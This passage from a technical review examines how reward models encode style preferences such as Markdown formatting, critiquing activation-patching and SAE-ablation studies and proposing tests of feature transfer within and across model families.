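Nadaf used activation patching to test whole blocks instead of selected features. For one preference pair each from helpfulness, correctness and safety, he went through a model's 64 attention and MLP blocks one at a time, replacing each block's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one. He then compared the change in score with the block's attribution. If attribution identified the blocks that causally affect the score, ranking the blocks by attribution would agree with ranking them by score change.

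| Pair | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLPs had the largest attributions but almost no patching effect. The largest patching effects came from the first layer's MLP (30.31 units), the second layer's MLP (11.53) and the first layer's attention (6.09). In the correctness pair, the largest effects came from the attention blocks of layers 11, 9 and 14.

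These large early effects probably reflect general damage. In Skywork, preferred helpfulness answers score an average of 6.4 units higher than rejected ones, so a change of 30.31 is almost five times what it would typically take to erase the preference. The two answers contain different words, and the patch matches them only by position. If the 50th token is "oven" in one answer and "because" in the other, the patched model combines the starting vector for one word with the first MLP's output for the other. Every later layer then works from garbled input, which would disrupt the scoring of almost any answer, whatever its style.

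Nadaf attributes the small late effects to redundancy, since other paths can compensate when a late MLP changes. But only a normalization step and the head follow the last MLP, so no other path can compensate for a change there. Changing its output at the last token should change the score by roughly its attribution, which was 5.60 units for this pair. More likely, the patch never reached the last token. Nadaf's code copies activations only over the positions that both answers have, so if the preferred answer is longer, its final token keeps its original activations. Patching the last MLP at earlier positions can't affect the score, because no later attention layer can carry the change to the last token.

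If so, the procedure causes part of the disagreement between attribution and patching. Attribution still doesn't establish causal importance, but the specific correlations are weak evidence, especially because they rest on one pair per dimension. A larger sample is feasible, since a full set of patches takes about 30 minutes per pair on a single GPU. None of the patched pairs tested verbosity or formatting, so the experiment doesn't locate style in any layer.

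### A test for style in a particular layer

To show that a layer carries style specifically, a researcher has to find that an edit there changes the effect of style much more than the effect of content. This requires two sets of answer pairs, one in which the answers differ only in formatting and one in which they differ only in correctness. The researcher removes the formatting signal at one layer and measures the average score gap in each set.

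Suppose that Markdown initially adds 2.0 points and correctness adds 3.0. The table shows three possible results of an edit at layer 2.

| Result of the edit | Markdown gap | Correctness gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 → 0.5 | 3.0 → 2.9 | The edit removes mainly style |
| B | 2.0 → 0.5 | 3.0 → 0.8 | The edit damages scoring in general |
| C | 2.0 → 1.9 | 3.0 → 2.9 | The score doesn't depend much on what the edit removed |

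The effect in Result A would need to be larger than that of the same edit with random directions of equal size and, for an SAE, that of reconstruction alone. Repeating the edit at every layer would show whether layer 2 matters more than the others. If removing the formatting signal at layer 20 lowered scores just as much, the signal would just be passing through layer 2 on its way to the score. Adding the removed component to plain answers should also raise their scores by about 1.5 points, as much as removing it lowered the scores of Markdown answers.

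Sun and colleagues come closest to running this test. Their Normal comparisons measure content with style held constant, and the results resemble A. But they edited several layers together and reported accuracies instead of score gaps, so their results support a causal role for the chosen features as a group, not for any single layer.

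## Reusing style features across reward models built on the same base model

Sun and colleagues also tested whether formatting features found in one reward model work in others. They took the features they had selected in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ablated them in the five other Llama reward models. They didn't need a new search because all six models use the same SAE dictionary, so feature 10175 of layer 3, for example, is the same direction in every model.

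The table gives the Easy–Hard gap and average accuracy on RM-Bench before any edit, with each model's own features ablated, and with Skywork's features ablated. Base-RM and Ins-RM are short for Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2.

| Reward model | Gap, baseline | Gap, own features | Gap, Skywork's features | Average, baseline | Average, own features | Average, Skywork's features |
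|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 30.2 | 17.3 | 4.8 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| QRM | 40.3 | 26.2 | 19.8 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| Ins-RM | 46.9 | 37.0 | 23.9 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| Base-RM | 34.5 | 26.9 | 20.1 | 69.9 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
| Tulu | 58.0 | 42.2 | −8.1 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 60.0 |

Skywork's features shrank the gap in all five models more than the models' own features did. In Tulu, the gap became negative, so the model is now more accurate when style favours the wrong answer.

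### Where the transfer works and where it does damage

Sun and colleagues emphasise Hard accuracy, which rose in every model. Results on the other two splits were less favourable. This table shows the change from baseline, in percentage points, after ablating Skywork's features.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork itself | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| URM | −11.2 | −1.1 | +14.2 |
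| QRM | −11.9 | −3.4 | +8.6 |
| Ins-RM | −14.8 | −0.1 | +8.2 |
| Base-RM | −13.1 | −3.2 | +1.3 |
| Tulu | −37.7 | −10.4 | +28.4 |

Reusing features works most clearly for URM, whose Hard accuracy rises from 53.7 to 67.9 percent while its Normal accuracy barely changes. Its average accuracy is slightly higher with the reused features than with its own.

Base-RM is close to a failure. It gains 1.3 points on Hard but loses 5.0 on average, so the gap between Easy and Hard narrows mainly because the model gets worse at Easy comparisons.

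Tulu's gain on Hard is the largest of the five, but the edit removed some of the model's ability to recognise a correct answer along with its strong preference for style. If the edit had removed only the style preference, accuracy on all three splits would have ended near Tulu's original Normal accuracy of 73.8 percent, but the accuracies ended at 54.2, 63.4 and 62.3 percent.

Ablating each model's own features raised accuracy on Hard more than it lowered accuracy on Easy for all of these models except Base-RM, as expected from a smaller style bonus. Ablating Skywork's features did so only for URM. Ins-RM is puzzling because its Normal accuracy is intact, but its Easy loss is nearly twice its Hard gain. The ablation may lower the scores of formatted answers by amounts that vary a lot from prompt to prompt. That variation would add errors when the two responses differ in style and mostly cancel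 out when they don't.

### Why borrowed features have a larger effect

Sun and colleagues attribute the larger losses to differences in how the models use shared features. Tulu, for example, may rely on formatting features to score clarity or structure. This could explain why the same edit has a larger effect in Tulu than in URM, but not why Skywork's features have a larger effect in Tulu than Tulu's own do.

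Ablating the same features in the same model always gives the same result, so either Tulu's list differs from Skywork's or the two experiments differ in some other way. The paper reports feature overlaps only between searches within Skywork, not between the lists of different models. It also doesn't restate the number of features used in the transfer test, though the default elsewhere is ten. Comparing the models' lists would be easy, because the reward models and SAEs are public and a search takes a few minutes on four GPUs.

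If the lists do differ, a small difference could be enough. The search ranks features by how they respond to Markdown and takes no account of how much they affect the score. To a first approximation, feature j contributes

bonus from feature j ≈ aⱼ · gⱼ

where aⱼ is how much more active the feature is on the Markdown version, and gⱼ is how much the score rises per unit of activation. Here is an invented case with three features, in which the search keeps the two with the highest a:

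| Feature | a in Skywork | a in Tulu | g in Skywork | g in Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The search picks features A and B in Skywork, and A and C in Tulu. Ablating A and C in Tulu lowers its Markdown bonus by 0.8 points (0.6 from A and 0.2 from C). Ablating Skywork's pair in Tulu lowers the bonus by 2.5 points (0.6 from A and 1.9 from B), although the two models represent Markdown almost identically. In Skywork, ablating A and B lowers the bonus by only 1.0 points.

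Near-ties like this should sometimes favour a model's own list, but in these results they never do. Ablating a model's own features also narrows the gap least in Skywork, by 14.2 points, compared with 14.4 to 66.1 in the other models. This pattern looks systematic. Sun and colleagues may have ablated more features in the transfer test than in the main one, which would tend to narrow the gap further. Or Skywork's list may involve layers that the other lists don't, each of which adds reconstruction error. Sun and colleagues checked that error in Skywork and the base model, but report no such check for the five targets. A reconstruction-only run of each target at Skywork's layers would settle whether the second explanation is right.

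### How the six models are related

Two of the five target models are built directly on Skywork models, so the five successful transfers are weaker evidence than they would be if all the targets were independent of Skywork.

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built URM by adding a new head to Skywork and training the whole network for one pass over HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses rated on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. According to the model card on Hugging Face, they then froze everything except a gating layer, which combines the attribute scores, and trained that layer on Skywork's preference pairs. Skywork had already been trained on both datasets, so URM is Skywork after a short round of further training on the same data.

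QRM is even closer to a Skywork model, though to a later release. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, freezes the language model's layers and trains only the components after them, which estimate a distribution of scores for each attribute and mix those distributions with a gating network. For the version that Sun and colleagues tested, Dorka took the layers from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and otherwise used the same method. The hidden states given to the SAEs in QRM should therefore be identical to those of Skywork v0.2.

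This makes the QRM result a comparison between two Skywork releases. Skywork trained v0.2 from the same instruction-tuned Llama as the earlier release, on the same roughly 80,000 pairs minus 4,957 that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Formatting features should carry over between two such similar models, but the two feature lists have surprisingly different effects. In QRM, Easy accuracy is 81.1 percent after ablating the list found in its own layers and 75.9 percent after ablating the list from the earlier release. If the settings were the same, the choice of the top ten features must be sensitive to small changes in training.

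QRM would also allow a cleaner test of the scoring head, because it has the same layers as Skywork v0.2 but a different head. Ablating the same list of features in both models would show how much the head alone changes the effect.

The other three models are more distant relatives:

- Ins-RM started from the same instruction-tuned Llama as Skywork. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* (Ai2 is the research institute that released it) lists Skywork's v0.2 preference pairs among the training data, so it shares data with Skywork as well as a starting point.
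- Base-RM started from plain Llama-3.1-8B and never went through Meta's instruction tuning.
- Tulu started from Ai2's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B.

Replacing a model's own style features with Skywork's generally hurts accuracy more when the model shares less training with Skywork. Accuracy changes by +0.3 points in URM, −1.8 in QRM, −2.9 in Ins-RM, −4.3 in Base-RM and −8.1 in Tulu. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and Tulu also started with the largest style bonus. Still, Base-RM and Tulu are the most informative targets because they share only the original pretraining with Skywork, and they lose the most accuracy. Repeating the experiment with Tulu's or Base-RM's features as the source would show whether the difference in training causes the loss or whether Skywork's feature list is just imprecise.

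### Why one dictionary fits several fine-tuned models

Llama Scope's features come from the base model, so reusing them in reward models would not work if fine-tuning rearranged the hidden states. Researchers first studied whether it does in chat models, which are base models fine-tuned to hold conversations.

*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024) compares SAEs trained separately on the middle layers of base and chat models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues replaced the chat model's hidden states with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. For Mistral-7B's chat version, the loss was 1.70 with no replacement, 1.78 with the chat model's SAE and 1.80 with the base model's. Deleting the hidden states raised it to 10.37. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

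The transfer failed in the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions. Sharing a base model is therefore not enough, and the fine-tuning also has to be light. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?* (2024) found signs that some individual features still carried over in a Gemma 2B model even where the SAE's overall reconstruction was poor.

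Kissane and colleagues also excluded tokens with unusually large hidden states. These were under 1 percent of the total, but the SAEs reconstructed them so badly that they distorted the averages. Most were start-of-text markers. In the Mistral models, many of the others were newlines, which matter for studying layout.

Later work mostly supports the general result. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, found that base-model SAEs raised the loss of the 9-billion-parameter chat model only slightly more than SAEs trained on that model. But the base-model SAEs failed to reconstruct a larger share of the variation in the hidden states. The suggested explanation is that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token.

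That hypothesis fits SteerRM's results well, but its second half raises a problem for work on reward models. Features added by reward training could strongly affect the score while mattering little for predicting text, and a test based on prediction loss would miss them. It is therefore more relevant to measure how much the reconstruction changes the score, as Sun and colleagues did in Skywork.

A dictionary can also fit a fine-tuned model well overall but lose part of the direction that matters. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Gemma's base SAEs with versions trained further on chat data. Their loss was similar, but when they reconstructed the direction linked to refusing requests, the base SAEs' version had a cosine of 0.86 with the original and the chat SAEs' version had 0.98. Judging by the squared cosines (0.74 and 0.96), the base SAEs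 miss about a quarter of that direction and the chat SAEs miss 4 percent. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for a formatting direction in a reward model.

Despite these limits, researchers commonly reuse SAEs across models built on the same base model. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's base model, to several fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o.

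A crosscoder would show more directly which features are shared. It is a single dictionary trained on two models at once, in which each feature has one direction for the base model and another for the fine-tuned one (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*). A feature appears to be new if its base direction shrinks to almost nothing, but the penalty that keeps activations sparse may have removed a direction that the base model does use. Minder and colleagues therefore check how well the fine-tuned model's direction, once rescaled, reconstructs the base model's hidden states. A low scaling ratio indicates that the feature really is new. A crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu could show whether Tulu has formatting features that are missing from Llama Scope, which a list of features borrowed from Llama Scope cannot show.

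### A shared vocabulary with different weights

The transfer test supports limited sharing of style features across reward models. Llama-3.1-8B already had features that respond to Markdown, and removing one set of them reduces the effect of style on the score in every descendant tested, including Tulu and Base-RM. This would be unlikely if each reward model had learned its formatting features from scratch. But the test had no control that removed random features, which matters most for Tulu and Base-RM because their general accuracy also fell.

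The test doesn't support Sun and colleagues' stronger statement that the bias arises from shared representations "rather than model-specific training artifacts". The same edit narrows the gap by 14.4 points in Base-RM and 66.1 in Tulu. If the inherited features are the same, most of that difference must come from how each model's later layers and head use them, which depends on its training. Researchers could measure this by computing g for each feature in each model. Similar activations with different values of g would confirm that the models share the features but weight them differently.

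## Comparing reward models from different model families

Sun and colleagues also tested their method on GRM-Gemma2-2B. They ran a new search for formatting features in the Gemma Scope SAEs and ablated the top ten.

| GRM-Gemma2-2B on RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy–Hard gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 87.6 | 68.2 | 39.1 | 65.0 | 48.5 |
| After ablation | 83.3 | 68.1 | 44.8 | 65.4 | 38.5 |

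The gap shrinks by 10.0 points, compared with 7.6 to 15.8 points in the six Llama models when each used its own features. Normal accuracy hardly changes, so the edit did little general damage.

This replicates the method but does not transfer any Llama feature. The Gemma and Llama features could still group different kinds of markup together.

The paper also doesn't say which layers the ten Gemma features came from. Its layer charts cover only Llama-based models, so they don't show whether the concentration in layers 1 to 3 also occurs in Gemma. Shinoda and colleagues searched for neurons and found them mostly in the early layers of both a Gemma and a Llama reward model, but they measured something different.

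Nadaf found correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 between the layer-by-layer score gaps of Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, but this doesn't compare families either, since both are Llama models. Correlations this high can also occur when the two preferences form at different depths. For example, if one model's gap grows in proportion to depth t and the other's grows as t⁵, the first reaches half its final size halfway through the network and the second only after 87 percent of it, yet the two curves correlate at 0.82. Nadaf presents the figures as a reason to run a larger study that would include Gemma-based reward models, not as a general result.

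### Bias directions in language models that act as judges

The closest thing to a cross-family comparison of style encodings comes from judges, language models prompted to write a score as text. A judge has no reward head, but developers sometimes use its ratings in training as they would a reward model's. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges to rate answers from 1 to 10. The researchers altered the answers in seven ways meant to leave the facts intact, such as changing the length or tone, or adding a note about what other reviewers thought. Unfavourable alterations lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge, while favourable ones had little effect.

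Xu and colleagues could inspect only three of the seven judges in their study: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. For each type of bias, they fitted directions that separate the hidden states of altered answers from those of ordinary ones. They tested these directions in Llama, where adding the one for unfavourable verbosity shifted the score distribution by 1.46 points, compared with an average of 0.19 for random directions of the same length.

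They also compared the bias directions between models. Since the models' hidden states have different sizes, they first used a random projection to reduce each model's states to 1,024 dimensions. They then ran the models on 500 questions that all three tokenizers split the same way, and rotated the three sets of states to match as closely as possible. The table gives the cosines between the bias directions after this alignment.

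| Alteration | Llama–Qwen | Llama–Gemma | Qwen–Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that most reviewers disliked the answer | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Note that the answer was carefully revised | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Markers that undermine the answer's citations | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Random directions in this space have cosines of about ±0.03, so the agreement between models is far above chance. Xu and colleagues call this "partial transfer rather than universality", and contrast it with cosines of at least 0.91 within a model. But those higher cosines compare closely related ways of estimating a direction. In Llama, a direction based on the average shift and one from a classifier have a cosine of only 0.55 to 0.65, which is about the same as the cosine between two models when the same method is used for both.

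The cosines may also measure something less specific than each type of bias. When Xu and colleagues replaced one type's direction with another's in Llama, the scores still moved 39 to 45 percent as much. The directions evidently share a component, which might represent something as general as "this answer has an odd note attached". To show that the models also share the type-specific part, the study would need to compare different types across models, such as Llama's citation direction with Qwen's revision direction. If those cosines were also near 0.5, the figures in the table would be weak evidence that the models encode any particular bias in the same way.

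Two other choices may have made the agreement look worse than it is. First, the directions come from layer 25 in every model, which is about four fifths of the way through Llama's 32 layers but halfway through Gemma's 48, and the Llama–Gemma cosine is the lowest in each row. Second, 500 questions can determine a rotation in at most 500 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the match in the rest is arbitrary.

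The main limitation for style encodings is that Xu and colleagues didn't compare verbosity or tone between models, and none of their alterations concerns Markdown. They also didn't steer one model with another's direction, so their suggestion that a correction might work across families at reduced strength is a conjecture.

### Finding the same feature in two models

A hidden state has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, so the cosine between a Llama direction and a Gemma direction is undefined. The models also have different numbers of layers (32 and 26), and their tokenizers may split a phrase such as `**Note:**` differently. To compare the models despite these differences, researchers run both on the same text and look for relationships between their hidden states. They can pair the states at the end of each text, or at characters where both tokenizers end a token.

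**Similarity indices** summarise how closely two layers agree. One index, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), keeps the directions along which each model's states vary most. It then finds pairs of directions, one from each model, whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the texts, and averages those correlations. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used SVCCA to choose which layers to connect. For instance, layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B matched layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B most closely.

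This kind of similarity index can help in choosing which layers to compare, but it is nearly useless for telling whether two models encode a single style feature in the same way. If bold text accounts for 1 percent of the variation in a layer, two models could represent it in unrelated ways and still score high because of the other 99 percent. SVCCA might discard the direction for bold text in its first step.

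To match individual SAE features across models, researchers can record how active each feature is on a shared set of texts, then pair each Llama feature with the Gemma feature whose activations correlate with it most. This can pair the wrong features when different kinds of formatting often occur together. Suppose that of 100 answers, 30 contain both bold text and bullets, 2 contain only bold text, 2 contain only bullets, and 66 contain neither. A perfect bold detector in Llama would correlate at 0.91 with a perfect bullet detector in Gemma. Testing on texts that vary one kind of formatting at a time would distinguish the two detectors.

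For a stricter measure, Chen and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by its direct effect on the model's next-token prediction, then correlated these products between models. For reward models, the natural substitute would be the activation multiplied by w · d, where d is the feature's direction and w is the reward direction. Like attribution, this would miss any effect that passes through later layers.

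Transferring SAE features from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave weak evidence that models share formatting features. Structural features, which stay active when a sentence's content changes but its structure doesn't, transferred more consistently than semantic features, which tended to transfer either very well or badly. A detector for bold markers would presumably count as structural. However, both models belong to the same family.

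**Crosscoders** are dictionaries trained on two models at once. Each shared feature has a direction in both models, so researchers don't have to match features afterwards. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies them to models with different architectures and uses them to translate steering vectors, directions that researchers add to hidden states to change behaviour. To translate a vector from model A to model B, the procedure finds the shared features whose directions in model A have the highest cosines with the vector, then averages their directions in model B, weighted by those cosines.

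Suppose a bold-text direction in Llama has a cosine of 0.6 with one shared feature and 0.3 with another, and nearly zero with the rest. The translated direction for Gemma is

v_Gemma = (0.6 d₁ + 0.3 d₂) / 0.9

where d₁ and d₂ are the two features' directions in Gemma. If the two Llama directions are perpendicular, they account for 0.36 + 0.09 = 45 percent of the original vector's squared length. The remaining 55 percent doesn't reach Gemma at all. A failed transfer could then mean that Gemma lacks the feature or that the dictionary captured it badly.

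### Maps between hidden states

Researchers can also fit a map that predicts one model's hidden state from the other's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Chen and colleagues call such a map a stitch, because it lets the first layers of model A feed the last layers of model B. They fitted maps in both directions, with a penalty that encourages each to undo the other. Stitching GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model and 2.77 for the medium one, so the transfer preserved almost all of the small model's performance. Stitching Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B worked less well, with a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model and 2.36 for the 9B model.

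Steering vectors for the language of a response also carried over between the two Gemma models, but the mapped vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. Although producing a format is a different task from scoring one, that result is a reason not to assume that formatting will transfer easily just because it is simple.

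The same map can't carry both kinds of direction. Suppose Llama's hidden state is (a, c) and Gemma's is (2a, c), so Gemma represents the same information with the first number doubled. Adding (1, 1) to the Llama state is equivalent to adding (2, 1) to the Gemma state. But a probe that computes a + c in Llama has to halve Gemma's first number, so its direction in Gemma is (0.5, 1). In general,

- a steering vector v in A becomes M_{A→B} v in B
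- a probe p in A becomes (M_{B→A})ᵀ p in B

where the subscripts give the direction of the map. The constant b affects neither of these directions, because a steering vector is a difference between two states and b cancels. Not everyone follows this rule. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which uses vectors from small models to steer larger ones, adds the constant to the mapped vector. That pushes every mapped vector in a common direction that has nothing to do with the behaviour in question.

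Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, provide the most relevant cross-family results. They fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on neutral text, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The mapped probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target model's own probe had an AUC of 0.90, a mapped probe that kept 85 percent of the part above 0.5 would have an AUC of 0.84. Mapped steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than mapped probes kept of their performance in 11 of 12 comparisons.

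The difference between the two is less certain than it looks. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The two shares are also on different scales. Suppose a native probe separates two bell-shaped groups by two standard deviations, and the mapped probe keeps 70 percent of that separation. The mapped probe would still keep about 80 percent of the above-chance AUC, so the AUC share can understate how much separation is lost.

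Even so, these results make it risky to conclude that two models use a feature in the same way just because a probe mapped from one works on the other. A Llama probe for bold text could detect bold text in Gemma while the matching edit barely changed Gemma's score. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar mismatch within single models, where the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment wasn't the one that best changed the model's behaviour.

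A correction may transfer between models even when the cosine is low. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) mapped emotion vectors from one model to another, using maps fitted on neutral faces or generic photographs without emotion labels. The mapped vectors steered the target model even when they matched its own emotion vectors only modestly. This is possible because many directions can have the same effect. If a score is the dot product of the activations with w = (1, 1), adding a native vector (1, 0) raises it by 1.0 and adding a mapped vector (0.6, 0.8) raises it by 1.4, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.6. We therefore can't tell from the cosines of 0.47 to 0.62 between judges how well a correction would transfer.

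### Do models converge on the same representations?

The platonic representation hypothesis is a general reason to expect different models to share style features. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that capable models trained separately converge on similar representations because they all model the same underlying reality. If so, Llama and Gemma might represent most things the same way, apart from the choice of coordinates.

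*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes a precise version of this claim, that language and vision models agree "approximately up to a rotation". A rotation turns a set of vectors without stretching it, so this is a much stricter requirement than agreement up to a general linear map. The test fits a rotation on one set of concepts and uses it to steer a second model towards concepts left out of the fit. It compares the mapped vectors with the second model's own vectors, random directions, and vectors mapped by a rotation fitted to shuffled concept pairs. The shuffled control is particularly useful because it shows how much any well-fitted map would achieve without a real correspondence.

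If a rotation maps one reward model's features onto another's, the cosine between the bold direction and the heading direction should be about the same in a Llama reward model as in a Gemma one, because rotations preserve angles. The same should hold for every other pair of style directions. Researchers could check this without fitting a map between the models. A mismatch would rule out an exact rotation, but the features could still correspond under a more flexible map.

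Other researchers doubt the stronger forms of the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues think good models are unlikely to share every feature, and argue for a weaker version in which many features correspond. Xu and colleagues reach a similar view from their judges. Sadeghi and Becker object that agreement between models may depend on whether researchers read a concept with a probe or change it with a steering vector. Their results are some evidence against an exact rotation between models. If there were one, the same rule would apply to probes and steering vectors, and both would transfer perfectly.

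The hypothesis also doesn't apply well to style. A double asterisk means bold only by convention, so models wouldn't converge on a shared encoding of it by learning about the world. Llama and Gemma more likely learned the convention from similar web text, in which case a shared encoding would be evidence about their training data. Even if pretraining made their representations converge completely, reward models built on them could still use the same feature differently, since reward models can have opposite length biases.

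### A test with a bold-text feature

No published experiment appears to have transferred a style feature between reward models from different families, although the tools to do so exist. A researcher could start with the feature that responds to bold markers in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (layer 3, feature 10175) and try to ablate it in GRM-Gemma2-2B.

Ablation requires detecting the feature as well as removing it, so the test needs maps in both directions. For each Gemma hidden state h, the researcher converts it to Llama's coordinates, runs the Llama SAE's encoder on the result, and reads off the activation f of feature 10175. The edit then subtracts the feature's contribution in Gemma's coordinates:

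h′ = h − f · (M_{Llama→Gemma} d)

Here d is the feature's direction in Llama. This subtraction is the only change to Gemma's hidden state, so the SAE's reconstruction errors don't enter directly. The experiment measures the change in the bold bonus, which is the average score difference between answers that are identical except for the asterisks around certain phrases. A second set of pairs that differ only in correctness would show whether the edit damages scoring in general.

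The test depends heavily on the text used to fit the maps. On plain prose, Llama's activations barely vary along its bold direction, and ridge regression, which Sadeghi and Becker used, sets the map to zero along any direction without variation. The test would then fail even if the two models represented bold text identically. If the text contains plenty of bold, the map can connect Llama's bold direction to whatever represents bold in Gemma. Success would show that both models have a linear bold feature with a similar effect, which is a fairly weak form of sharing.

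A better design would fit the maps on text with headings, lists and italics but no bold, and then test them on text with bold. The maps could succeed only if bold relates to the other kinds of markup in a similar way in both models. Running both versions would distinguish the weak form of sharing from the strong one.

The mapped feature needs at least three comparisons: Gemma's own bold feature, random Gemma features that are similarly active, and the same Llama feature carried by a map fitted on shuffled pairs of texts. All the edits should have about the same effect on the scores of plain answers, so that none looks better just because it is larger. If R is the amount by which an edit reduces the bold bonus, the share of the native effect that transfers is

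ρ = (R_mapped − R_random) / (R_native − R_random)

Suppose that bold initially adds 1.0 points to Gemma's score. The table gives the bonus left after each edit in four invented outcomes.

| Outcome | Native feature | Mapped feature | Random feature | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 | The mapped feature does most of the work of the native one (ρ = 0.82) |
| B | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 | The feature isn't shared, or the map failed |
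| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The mapped feature has no specific effect |
| D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | The chosen native feature has little effect, so there is nothing to compare |

Outcome A would also require the bonus to stay near 0.95 with the shuffled map. Otherwise, the result could come from a direction that affects the score regardless of where it came from.

Outcome B is the hardest to interpret, but the activation f would help by showing whether the mapped detector responds to bold text in Gemma. If it responds and subtracting the feature still changes nothing, the two models share a way of detecting bold but not its effect on the score. If it doesn't respond, the researcher could check the map with a feature that both models almost certainly have, such as one for digits or the end of a sentence.

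The procedure also needs a test on a case where the answer is known. Skywork's formatting features reduce the effect of style in URM when researchers reuse them directly, so a fitted map between those two Llama models should reproduce most of that reduction. If it doesn't, a failure in Gemma would more likely come from a problem with the map than from how Gemma encodes style.

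## What training experiments show about the origin of the encodings

Two reward models could share a style encoding because they started from the same base model or because they learned from similar preference data. If pretraining supplies the features that detect style and preference training sets how much they affect the score, reward models with the same base model should share those features even when their preference data differs. Training different base models on the same preference data would also produce reward models that rely on style to a similar degree. Experiments can test these predictions by varying either the base model or the preference data and holding the other fixed.

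### Injecting a preference for bold text or lists

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to give a reward model a format preference. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained the pattern they were testing. They then added pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had the pattern. For each mixture, they trained a new reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its win rates.

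| Biased pairs added | Win rate, bold (%) | Win rate, lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5 |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70 percent is at most about 500 pairs. Such a small number can have a large effect because the two answers in each pair have the same content, so the model can lower its loss on them only by rewarding the pattern. Nothing in the rest of the data counteracts this effect, since Zhang and colleagues had removed the pattern from it. In an ordinary dataset, where bold text appears in both preferred and rejected answers, 500 biased pairs would probably have a smaller effect.

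The results suggest that Llama-3 already had features for lists. About 100 training pairs raised the win rate for lists by 20 points, which seems like too few pairs to learn such features from scratch but enough to change the weight on existing ones. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues didn't examine the model's layers.

The preference itself seems to come mainly from the data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without removing any patterns, and it had win rates of 89.0 percent for bold text and 92.5 percent for lists. When they removed the patterns and used the same base model, both rates fell close to 50 percent. The rate for bold text was still 57.5 percent, which they describe as a significant bias. That bias could have come from pretraining. But with 200 test pairs, this is barely outside the range we would expect by chance, and another of their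 reward models, trained without either pattern, scored 49.0 percent.

### General rules and memorised exceptions

In ordinary preference data, style features occur alongside many other properties, and some pairs contradict any simple rule. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied how reward models handle those exceptions. They used two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and COMMUNITY, and trained the same Llama-3.2-1B reward model on 25 subsets of each. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. Their measure of memorisation is

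memorisation = P(correct | pair in the training data) − P(correct | pair held out)

If the model gives the preferred answer a 0.9 probability of winning when trained on the pair, and 0.4 when trained without it, the memorisation score is 0.5.

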